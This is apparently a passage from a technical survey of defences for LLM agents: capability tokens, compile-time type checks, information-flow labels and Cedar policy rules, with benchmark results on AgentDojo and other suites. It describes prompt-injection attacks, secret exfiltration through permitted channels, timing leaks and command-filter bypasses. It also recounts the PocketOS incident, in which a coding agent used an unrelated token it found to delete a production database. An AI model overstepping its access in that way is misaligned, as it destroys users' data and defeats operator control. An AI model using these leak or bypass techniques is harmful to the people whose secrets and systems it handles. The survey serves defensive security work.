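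An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let *b* be the number of calls the token allows, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations it permits. The new token, with values *b′*, *e′* and *d′*, must keep the same action and resource and satisfy

*b′ ≤ b*, *e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*.

Because *d* falls at every step, no chain of delegation can go on forever. The gateway checks the whole chain back to the token the policy engine issued.

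Unlike an agent in the classical design, an AgentCap agent starts with no tokens and has to request them, so its reach depends on which requests the policy engine approves as well as on the tokens it holds. The declared purpose adds little protection against a misled model, because the model supplies it. The token's listed fields do not include a payment's recipient, so the trusted software around the agent has to ensure that the payment it sends is the one the engine approved.

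*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) narrows each capability to one exact action, including its target and effect. The gate uses up the capability before the action runs. In 400 coding episodes, the gate let through no unauthorised actions, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely.

### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common test of such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, and 949 attacked cases in which the data the agent reads includes an injected instruction. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while a transaction record contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. InjecAgent, a separate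 benchmark, has 1,054 attacked cases in which the attacker tries either to cause direct harm or to steal data.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both benchmarks with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | Utility under attack with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
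| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4, and on InjecAgent by 11.7 and 5.9 points respectively. It still did better than Progent, in which a language model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 74.9% of tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent.

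The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o did not break AgentCap's guarantee that every call satisfies the policy. Some aimed only to make the agent write a misleading answer, which involves no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. The guarantee is deterministic, but the attack success rate depends on how complete the policy is. The researchers wrote their policies from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks before the runs. A company can't list its future tasks as completely, so it should expect more gaps in its policy or more refusals. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

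### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Coding agents often keep access to a file or command long after they have finished with it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a gate that grants extra access for part of a task and then removes it. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, and later requests a second source file. A task contract, written in advance, allows that request, so Portico creates temporary references for reading and editing the file. Portico cancels these references when the tests pass.

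Only a trusted event, such as a test that the gate itself ran or a person's approval, can end or renew access. The model's statement that it has finished does not count. After access ends, the model still has the file's name in its context and can still output it, but the name alone no longer opens the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reopen the file, Portico always refused and the other version always allowed it. This result follows from the design, so the test mostly confirms that the software works as intended. In six further cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission to change files, alter version-control data or send network traffic. Portico blocked all six, and all six succeeded without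 revocation.

Cancelling permissions early can also stop legitimate work. On a set of tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permitted resources. They completed 21% when they could not request anything extra. In a separate test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with Portico, and all 42 when permissions were left in place. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no trusted way to restore it.

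The problem also arises when one agent gives work to another, since the helper may start after someone has cancelled the original task. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it. In five tests where the task had already been cancelled, DelegateGuard blocked the helper every time, whereas a fixed list of allowed destinations never did.

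### Checking the effects of each call

In *PACE*, capabilities come from the user's authenticated request, and text from the model cannot create or widen them. Just before each tool call, the system makes two checks. One looks for recorded paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect, and proposes a way to cut them. The other works out the call's concrete effects, such as which resource it will change and whether the change will last, and compares each effect with the capabilities.

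The evaluation of PACE covered eight benchmarks and three models. On AgentDojo, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from 48% to 0% for Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. Utility fell by less than three points for each model.

In an ablation, researchers ran 1,167 cases on Qwen-3.8-27B with different parts of the system switched on or off. In the AgentDojo cases, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time without a defence, and either the path check or the effect check alone reduced this to zero. But agents completed 13.6% of their tasks with only the path check, compared with 64.6% with only the effect check and 76.8% with no defence. On another benchmark, PASB, the path check alone reduced attack success only from 41.4% to 31.0%, while every version with the effect check reduced it to zero.

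The researchers credit the effect check with most of the security gains, but their experiment switched on the capabilities, the calculation of effects and the comparison together, so it does not separate their contributions. On each benchmark, several partial versions were as secure as the full system. On the cases from the AgentDyn benchmark, the full system cut utility from 66.7% to 33.3%.

PACE also has a proved guarantee, but it covers a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, and it can repair a call without checking the result again. A search for new attacks on the tested version succeeded on none of 30 goals outside the user's request, compared with 21 without a defence. With only 30 goals, the true success rate could still be as high as 11.4% at 95% confidence.

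### Legitimate permissions used for the wrong purpose

A capability that lets an agent refund only order 4417 limits the loss from a wrong refund to the price of that order. It doesn't ensure that the refund is deserved, so the agent may still be persuaded to refund a customer who is owed nothing.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit on protecting secrets. Suppose a system decides whether to allow a message based on its sender, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, but ignores its content and length. If the system allows a harmless message to a destination the attacker can read, it will also allow a message with the same details and a secret in its text, because it can't distinguish the two. For this to work, the secret must travel under labels that the destination accepts, or the agent must be able to drop the secret's label. In the researchers'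 adversarial tests, the agent declared its own labels, so this condition was easy to meet.

Of the five office workflows simulated in the experiments, only code review had a legitimate destination that outsiders could read, namely a public comment. Without a defence, a Qwen2.5-7B agent leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard, it leaked data in 9, all through the review comment.

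A filter that reads the messages can close this channel. In a separate set of 26 attacks, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks, while DelegateGuard allowed three. But the filter also blocked four of five legitimate messages, because the user or an internal system was supposed to receive the same data.

### Grants that are too broad

A capability system enforces whatever permissions it is given, including unwise ones. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by changing only the initial permissions. When they granted the minimum each task needed, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks. When they added one external web address as a convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The other 15 failed because they relied on revoked capabilities. Other mistakes made the system too strict. For example, leaving out the permission to transmit data blocked all 45 legitimate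 runs.

Software can find some of these mistakes before deployment. AgentCap includes a program that checks which permissions an agent could hold at the same time, and in particular whether it could both read sensitive data and send messages outside. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program found no such pair, but it did find that two conflicting rules prevented any agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer. The program cannot check whether a policy is right to list an outside address as legitimate.

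### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's API. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared from view when it was deleted.

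Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit a token, so every token was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that Railway did offer tokens restricted to a workspace or to a project and environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the options clear. He also reports that Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote about the incident.

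The two accounts agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required and that the agent could read it. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted production data. But the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where they work but not which operations they allow. None of them could be limited to changing domains, which was all Crane needed.

The deletion also illustrates Miller's distinction between permission and authority. The agent had permission to read files and send web requests. Its authority included everything that any credential in those files allowed, and nobody had listed those credentials. Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing outside the model enforced those rules.

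Railway's token worked for anyone who had a copy. An AgentCap token found in a file would fail if a different agent presented it, and would probably have expired already. Railway also runs a server for AI tools. Users connect to it through a browser and choose which projects the tool can reach, and its tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. These limits protect the database only if the agent cannot also find an older, broader token and call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

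## Type systems that reject unsafe programs before they run

AgentCap and PACE check each tool call while the agent is running. Many agents now write short programs that make several tool calls, and a compiler can check the whole program before it runs. This check relies on types, which programmers have long used to catch mistakes.

### What a type checker does

A type describes what an expression can produce, such as a whole number, a piece of text, or a function that takes an order and returns a receipt. The type checker is the part of a compiler that works out a type for every piece of a program from the program's text alone, and rejects the program if the pieces do not fit together. For example, it rejects a program that passes a customer's name to a function that expects an amount.

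Some type systems also record effects, which are things a program does besides computing a result, such as writing a file or sending mail. In Haskell, an expression of type `Int` computes a whole number and does nothing else, whereas one of type `IO Int` may also read files or use the network. If any step of a program performs such an effect, the type of the whole program must include `IO`.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates this with a calculator that anyone on the internet can query. The developer asks the model for a program of type `Int`. A hostile user asks it to delete all the files on the server and compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write that program, but the deletion command has an `IO` type, so the compiler rejects the program.

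In an agent of this kind, the model writes a program and the compiler checks it against the type the developer specified. If the check fails, the program does not run, and the model receives the error messages and tries again. Because only accepted programs run, anything the type system guarantees for all accepted programs holds for every program that runs, whatever the model writes. This guarantee is a hard invariant under certain assumptions, including that the compiler is correct.

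Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. Let traces(*e*) be the set of all sequences of outside actions that a program *e* can produce. A type *t* guarantees a property *P* if, for every program *e*,

*if e has type t, then P(traces(e)) holds.*

Their theorem states that such guarantees survive when developers add calls to an agent to the language. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary program that queries the model, checks the reply against the expected type and runs the reply if it passes. This replacement has the same type and produces the same actions as the original call, so the old guarantee applies to it. The model's program may contain further agent calls, which the proof handles by induction on nesting depth. The proof assumes that the surrounding software, including the retry loop, is in the same language, but assumes nothing about what the model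 writes.

*P* is a property of a set of runs, so it can be a hyperproperty, which a gate usually cannot enforce. A type checker works from the program's text, like the compilers that Schneider left out of his analysis, so it can reject every program in which a secret influences a public output. But it must also reject some harmless programs. For example, the compiler rejects a calculator program that contains a deletion command in a branch that never runs, because no checker can determine in every case which branches will run.

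Rejecting a program before it runs also prevents it from leaving a task half done. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its program subtracts the 50 but then returns a sentence. A system that caught the mistake only at run time would already have changed the balance, but the compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. An accepted program can still fail halfway, for instance if a payment service stops responding.

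### Capture sets in TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines types with object capabilities. Its system, TACIT, compiles an agent's programs and runs the ones that pass. The programs are written in Scala 3, which has an experimental feature called capture checking. The researchers treat the cloud model that writes the programs as a possible attacker.

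In Scala, a capability such as an open file is an ordinary value in the program. Capture checking adds a capture set to each type, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type may use. If *f* is a file, then a function that takes some text and writes it to *f* has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

Here `String` is the input type, `Unit` means the function returns nothing of interest, and `{f}` is the capture set. A function with an empty capture set is pure, meaning it holds no capabilities and so cannot write, print or send anything. The compiler may overestimate a capture set but never omits a capability that the value can use.

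Capture sets stop a program from keeping a file reference for longer than it should. To use files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a directory and a block of code. The function creates a reference, *fs*, runs the block with it, and returns the block's result. An agent might try to extend its access by returning a function that reads a file later. That function uses *fs*, so its capture set contains *fs*. But the result's type must also be valid outside the block, where *fs* does not exist, so it cannot mention *fs*. The compiler finds no valid type for the result and rejects the program. It also catches a reference inside a list or in a variable that outlives the block. In an ordinary capability system, the owner would have to revoke such a reference while the program runs, as Alice did with her switch.

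Types enforce only part of the limit on file access. The compiler often cannot determine which path a program will use, so TACIT's library checks each path at runtime and blocks any outside the permitted directory. The agent's own program specifies that directory, so an operator who wants a tighter limit has to build it into the library.

### Secrets that an agent can process without reading

Some tasks require an agent to work with data it should not see. When a TACIT program reads a file from a protected directory, it receives the text inside a container called `Classified`. The agent cannot open the container and can only pass a function to its `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new `Classified` container.

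The `map` method accepts only pure functions. A function that converts the secret to capital letters is pure, so the compiler accepts it. A function that writes the secret to *f* has *f* in its capture set, so the compiler rejects it. The compiler also rejects a function that prints the secret or sends it over the network.

In one scenario, a user wants to know what changed between versions of some confidential contracts. The agent writes a program that reads the contracts, computes the differences and passes them to a second language model, which the user trusts and which has no tools. The second model's summary is also `Classified`. When the program prints it, the user sees the summary, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. An instruction hidden in a contract could still distort the summary, because the second model reads it, but it could not trigger a tool call.

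### What TACIT achieved in tests

Odersky and colleagues tested the `Classified` wrapper on a sample software project with a directory of API keys and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary user tasks with each of 10 injected attacks, for 120 trials. The more advanced attacks included ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In 11 further trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone with authority, such as an administrator replacing credentials in an emergency. They ran each model through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

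| Model | Wrapper | Secure with injected attacks | Secure with malicious users | Secure overall | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 91.6% | 88.3% |

The perfect scores follow from the design, so the rows without the wrapper are more informative. They show how much security depends on the model when nothing else protects the secrets. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task, so the higher utility with the wrapper probably doesn't mean that types make agents more capable.

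Agents did about as well on ordinary tasks when they wrote typed programs. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which an agent changes flights or handles orders. Three models each solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more of its tasks with Scala programs than with standard tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems.

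The researchers also adapted the four AgentDojo settings to TACIT. Across 1,926 attacked runs with two models, the benchmark recorded one successful injection. In that run, the user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark counted any mention of the other hotel as a success. Odersky and colleagues reply that the type system worked correctly, because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. They are right, although the user did see the attacker's advertisement.

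They describe TACIT's utility on AgentDojo as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python and an interpreter tracks data as the plan runs. But the scores differ widely. Agents using o4-mini-high completed 52.9% of office tasks under TACIT and 81.4% under CaMeL, while those using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 64.3% of travel tasks under TACIT and 1.4% under CaMeL.

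### A bibliography without invented entries

Types can also control where data comes from. Zhou and colleagues consider an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. An agent that can run any Python code could write an invented entry to the file. A tool that fetches an entry and saves it in a single step would prevent this, but then the agent could not sort or filter the entries with code.

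Their system, ELBA, uses Haskell to avoid this choice. Its bibliography library defines a type called `Trusted` and hides the constructor, the function that creates values of that type. The agent can get a `Trusted` entry only by fetching one from DBLP, and the library's function for writing to the file accepts nothing else. The agent could still try to write to the file with Haskell's standard function, so the developer requires the program to have the type `BibIO`, which covers only the library's own operations. The standard function has an `IO` type, so a program that uses it fails the type check.

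In 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, ELBA produced 925 citations, all with the correct authors, year and identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got at least one of these details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The types guarantee only the source of each entry, so an agent could still fill the file with real papers on the wrong subject.

An ELBA program can call another agent. For example, the agent might run one search, look at the first result, and leave the rest to a sub-agent. Because this call is inside a `BibIO` program, the compiler requires the sub-agent's program to have the type `BibIO` too. The parent can impose a stricter type, such as one that allows no effects, but not a looser one. AgentCap has similar rules for delegating tokens, but its gateway has to check the chain of tokens during the run.

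### Labels that travel with data

`Trusted` and `Classified` protect data only while it stays inside the wrapper. Information-flow control is more general. It labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where that data, and anything derived from it, may go.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the labels U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can have either label, both or neither. When a program combines values, the result receives all of their labels. A tool may use a value only if it permits every label on that value. A payment tool might permit S but not U, so that text from a stranger cannot determine where money goes.

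The choices a program makes can also carry information. If an agent emails "hello" only when an account balance exceeds some threshold, the text is harmless, but the email's arrival reveals something about the balance. The system therefore also keeps a label for the current point in the program, based on the conditions that led there.

Code that doesn't run can leak information too. Suppose a program sets a variable *rich* to true, and then sets it to false if a secret balance is below a threshold. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs. A system that labels only the assignments it executes will leave *rich* unlabelled, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A type checker can avoid this error because it examines both branches. A system that tracks labels during the run can instead stop any program that tries to change an unlabelled variable in a branch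 that depends on a secret.

### Why labels disappear inside a language model

A language model receives everything as plain text, so an agent that reads a secret document and an untrusted web page loses the labels that marked them as secret and untrusted. Any part of the text may influence the agent's next output, and the output doesn't record which part did. The model can also restate a secret in new words, so searching for copies doesn't solve the problem. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL loses its labels in this way whenever a value enters the model's conversation. TACIT avoids the problem by keeping classified text out of the agent's conversation.

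Garby and colleagues instead give the whole conversation one label. It accumulates the labels of everything that enters the conversation, and all the model's replies inherit it. They proved, and checked in Lean, that a result can then depend only on inputs whose labels it carries, although other inputs can still affect whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

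The disadvantage is that one untrusted message can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* makes this point about labels on an agent's context in general. An agent that reads a stranger's email might be unable to pay a bill, even if the email had nothing to do with the bill.

The usual remedy is to divide the work between a planning model that calls the tools and a quarantined model, without tools, that reads the untrusted data. The quarantined model returns its results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a way to keep untrusted data from tainting the planner's context. CaMeL uses this design, and according to Zhou and colleagues, its planner has to write the whole program before it reads any data.

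ELBA is more flexible. It uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a label for the running computation. If a program fetches a page from an unknown website, the label records that the website has influenced the program, and a later attempt to write to the user fails. But the program can run a sub-agent in a separate computation and receive the result as a sealed value, which leaves the parent's label unchanged. For example, a sub-agent could read some messages and draft a reply, and the parent could pass the sealed draft to a sending tool that checks its label against the recipient. The sub-agent can also use tools, as far as its label allows. LIO makes these checks at run time, and the types ensure that no program can bypass them.

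All these systems need correct initial labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes the system Fides, assumes that data arrives with labels or that something can infer them. In one AgentDojo task, the planner did not return the correct password reset link from the user's mailbox because it could not distinguish trusted from untrusted senders.

### A simulated worst case

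Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models. Every model resisted all 105 injections in each attack setting, even without policies, so the test did not show whether the policies would help against a better attack. OpenAI's automated attack system, for example, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences.

The researchers then assumed that every injection would work. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing an injected instruction, their software deleted the sub-agent's real task and left the attacker's text as its only prompt. They ran the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times for each model (735 runs), both with and without policies.

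| Model | Injections resisted without policies | Injections resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The perfect scores include a manual correction. AgentDojo had counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address. The policies permit this, and the researchers found no violation when they reviewed the runs.

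This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score, because the result does not depend on how well a model resists persuasion. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and nobody designed them to exploit gaps in these policies.

The policies also prevented a good deal of legitimate work. With Opus 4.7, completed tasks fell by about a third, from 523 to 351. In runs without an attack, the model completed 18 of 21 tasks without policies and 10 with them. CaMeL had a larger drop with the same model, from 15 to 5. However, ELBA took about three times as long to run because its agents call the model again after reading data.

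Zhou and colleagues reply that a strict policy can still be useful as a filter. The system could carry out whatever the policy allows and ask a person about the rest. That would save some approvals, but under attack each of the four models completed fewer than half of the tasks within the policy, so people would still have to decide many cases.

### What accepted programs can still do wrong

A program can pass every compiler check and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that it may use a faulty algorithm, call the wrong one of two permitted tools, or return a plausible but false answer. The compiler doesn't catch these mistakes because it rejects only programs that break its rules. Zhao and colleagues recommend human review or tests for them, while Odersky and colleagues say that correctness was never one of their goals.

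An attacker can also get the model to misuse a capability that its task requires. LACUNA, from the same group as TACIT, lets a running program request its next piece of code from the model and checks that code in place. In LACUNA's version of AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. As in other capability systems, the protection depends on how tightly the developer limits permissions.

Timing can reveal secrets even when no data leaves the wrapper. An agent could write a pure function that finishes immediately if the first bit of a key is 0 but runs for several seconds if it is 1. Anyone who can measure the delay learns that bit. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination from their guarantee and describe such a leak as a single bit. But an agent that can submit many programs could test a different bit each time, so 128 programs might reveal a 128-bit key. Limits on running time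 and on the number of attempts would slow the leak.

Garby and colleagues calculate how much a program can reveal by failing to finish. Take two runs that differ only in a secret, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their probabilities of never finishing. For any public result, the difference between its probabilities in the two runs is at most

*(d₁ + d₂) / 2.*

A program that nearly always finishes therefore reveals very little in one run. The bound does not cover timing, and the researchers warn that a retry loop outside the protected language can repeat a small leak until it has revealed the whole secret.

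The type checker does not check programs that the agent launches outside the language. TACIT can restrict these to a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues suggest permitting safe ones, such as *git diff* and *sbt*, and also using a sandbox. However, *sbt* is a build tool that runs code from the project's build files. An agent that can edit those files can run any code, limited only by the sandbox.

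Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent with a full programming language seldom needs outside commands. They contrast this with rules that check a command's text against a list. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code let forbidden commands through when they came second in a compound command, because the software checked only the first part.

Most practical languages also contain features that override the type checker. Scala has unchecked casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type, and reflection, which finds functions by name while the program runs. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` makes code with side effects look pure to the type checker. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that forbids such features, and LACUNA's developers recommend the same mode. Zhou and colleagues point to Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that a developer can select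 with a compiler option. Zhao and colleagues advise treating a program as ordinary untrusted code if it is not restricted in this way.

The libraries themselves sometimes need unsafe features. For example, a cache in TACIT stores earlier results in a variable that the compiler does not track. This is harmless if the cache holds only results of a function that always gives the same answer to the same input. A programmer has to verify this and mark the code as safe, after which the compiler accepts it. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and each new domain needs a few hundred more, so a careful review is feasible. Odersky and colleagues add that researchers have formally proved a similar boundary sound for Rust, but not yet for Scala's safe mode, although proofs exist for the underlying capture types.

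The guarantee depends on some conditions that no type can enforce. The agent's secrets stay private only if the service that runs the trusted model keeps no record of what it receives, which the operator has to ensure. Faults in the compiler would also undermine the guarantee.

The compiler can also slow down or block useful work, particularly if the model writes the language badly. LACUNA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, compared with 90.0% for the same model with standard tool calls. That 14-point drop is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's programs on retail tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the share rose from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks. The researchers suspect that models struggle partly because training data contains little Scala, and they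 expect fine-tuning to help. ELBA's agents needed far fewer retries, about 0.1 per agent call, so most of its lost tasks resulted from its policies rather than compiler errors.

### Dividing the refund rule

The refund rule limits both the amount and the number of refunds on an order. Types can guarantee that every refund uses a price from the right table and passes through the right check, but the check itself usually has to happen while the program runs.

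A library could define a type `Order` and hide its constructor, as ELBA does with `Trusted`. The agent could obtain an `Order` only by looking it up in the shop's price table. The refund function would take an `Order` and an amount, so the model could not supply a false price. A custom effect type would block all other routes to the payment service.

Checking the amount against the price requires a refinement type, which restricts a type to the values that satisfy a condition. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky, 2026) gives the example `Int with x % 2 == 0`, the type of even numbers. A refund function could require an amount no greater than `order.price`. If the program refunds exactly `order.price`, a compiler can confirm the condition before the program runs. If the model writes 80, the compiler cannot confirm it, because the price is in a database and the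 program has not read it yet. The compiler can only require the program to compare the two numbers before it calls the refund function. A request for $80 on a $60 order would then compile but fail the comparison when the program runs.

The prototype by Bovel and colleagues assumes that every function in a condition is pure but doesn't check this. A condition that read the current price from the database would therefore compile, even though the price might change between the comparison and the payment. The researchers propose using capture checking to verify purity.

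Whether someone has already refunded an order depends on a record that keeps changing. Refinement types exclude conditions on variables that can change, since a condition that was true earlier may no longer hold. Two programs that pass the type checker could run in separate sessions, both find order 4417 unrefunded, and both refund it. The payment software therefore has to check and update the record in one indivisible step.

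Zhou and colleagues suggest linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once, as a future way to express single-use permissions. Linear types could stop one program from using the same refund permission twice, but the shop would still need the record because its software could issue two permissions for the same order.

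## Policy languages for rules a machine can check

Software has to compare each refund with the price of the order while the agent is running. A company can write that comparison in the model's prompt, in the code of the refund tool, or in a policy language, which is a restricted formal language for stating which requests to allow. Policy languages can express less than ordinary programming languages, which lets other software check the rules for mistakes before any agent runs.

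### Why the rules have their own language

Unlike a rule in the prompt, a rule in ordinary code binds the agent, but it is hard to get right and to review. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with TinyTodo, a hypothetical application for shared to-do lists. Before returning a list, the code checks four nested conditions to see whether the user is an administrator, owns the list, or is one of its readers or editors. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly. An auditor who wants to know whether editors can do everything readers can has to read the application's code, and adding a new type of user may require changes in several places.

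Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed the policy language Cedar to keep these rules separate from the application. The application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which returns Allow or Deny. Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy cannot change any data, so every decision finishes and the order of the policies makes no difference. These restrictions also allow software to translate a policy into a logical formula and analyze it.

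### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is the user or program that makes the request, the action is what it wants to do, and the resource is what it wants to do it to. The context holds other details, such as the amount of a refund. The engine also has access to an entity store, which contains data about principals and resources, such as the price of an order. A schema lists the types of entity, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. For the refund rule, the schema could be:

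```
entity Agent;
entity Order { price: Long, refunded: Bool };
action RefundOrder appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long }
};
```

`Long` is the type of whole numbers. Two policies then express the rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"RefundOrder",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= resource.price };

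forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"RefundOrder",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.refunded };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. It denies all other requests, including those that match no policy.

Suppose order 4417 cost $60 and nobody has refunded it. The support agent requests a $60 refund. The `permit` policy matches, because 60 is above zero and no greater than the price. The `forbid` policy does not match, because `refunded` is false. Cedar allows the request. The payment software then pays the customer and sets `refunded` to true.

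A second email then persuades the agent to request the same refund again. The `permit` policy still matches, but now the `forbid` policy matches too and overrides it, so Cedar denies the request. If the agent had asked for $80 the first time, neither policy would have matched, and Cedar would have denied the request by default.

A `forbid` policy always overrides `permit` policies, so a security team can write a prohibition once and know that no present or future `permit` policy will get around it. A colleague can still weaken the prohibition by editing it.

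### Mistakes that disable a rule

A policy can cause an error when the engine evaluates it, for example by referring to an attribute that does not exist. As Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine then ignores that policy and decides the request from the others. Ignoring a `permit` policy is harmless because it can only lead to more denials, but ignoring a `forbid` policy can allow a request that should have been denied. If the refund rule contained the typo `resource.refundd`, the ban on second refunds would cause an error every time and be ignored. Only the `permit` policy would then apply, so the agent could refund order 4417 repeatedly.

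Cedar's validator catches this mistake by checking each policy against the schema before anyone uses it. It also warns about policies that can never match. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy the validator accepts will not cause a type error, as long as the requests and data conform to the schema. Validation is optional, though, so a company has to make sure nobody skips it.

Their proofs concern a model of Cedar written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The engine that companies run is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long as the model. The developers compare the two every day on millions of random policies and requests. Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, and random testing revealed 21 more. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system that generates machine-checked C code for a narrower set of rules.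 It says that both approaches move the need for trust elsewhere rather than eliminate it.

### Comparing two policies over every request

People often rewrite policies, and a small change can have unexpected effects. Cedar's tools can compare the old and new versions over all possible requests and data. They use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

The tools first represent the request *r* and the stored data *s* by unknowns. They then translate each set of policies into a formula, so that *A(r, s)* is true exactly when the old policies allow the request and *B(r, s)* is true exactly when the new ones do. Finally, the solver looks for values that satisfy

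*A(r, s) ≠ B(r, s).*

If the solver finds values for which the two versions give different results, the tools turn them into a counterexample made up of a concrete request and a set of data. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the versions are equivalent.

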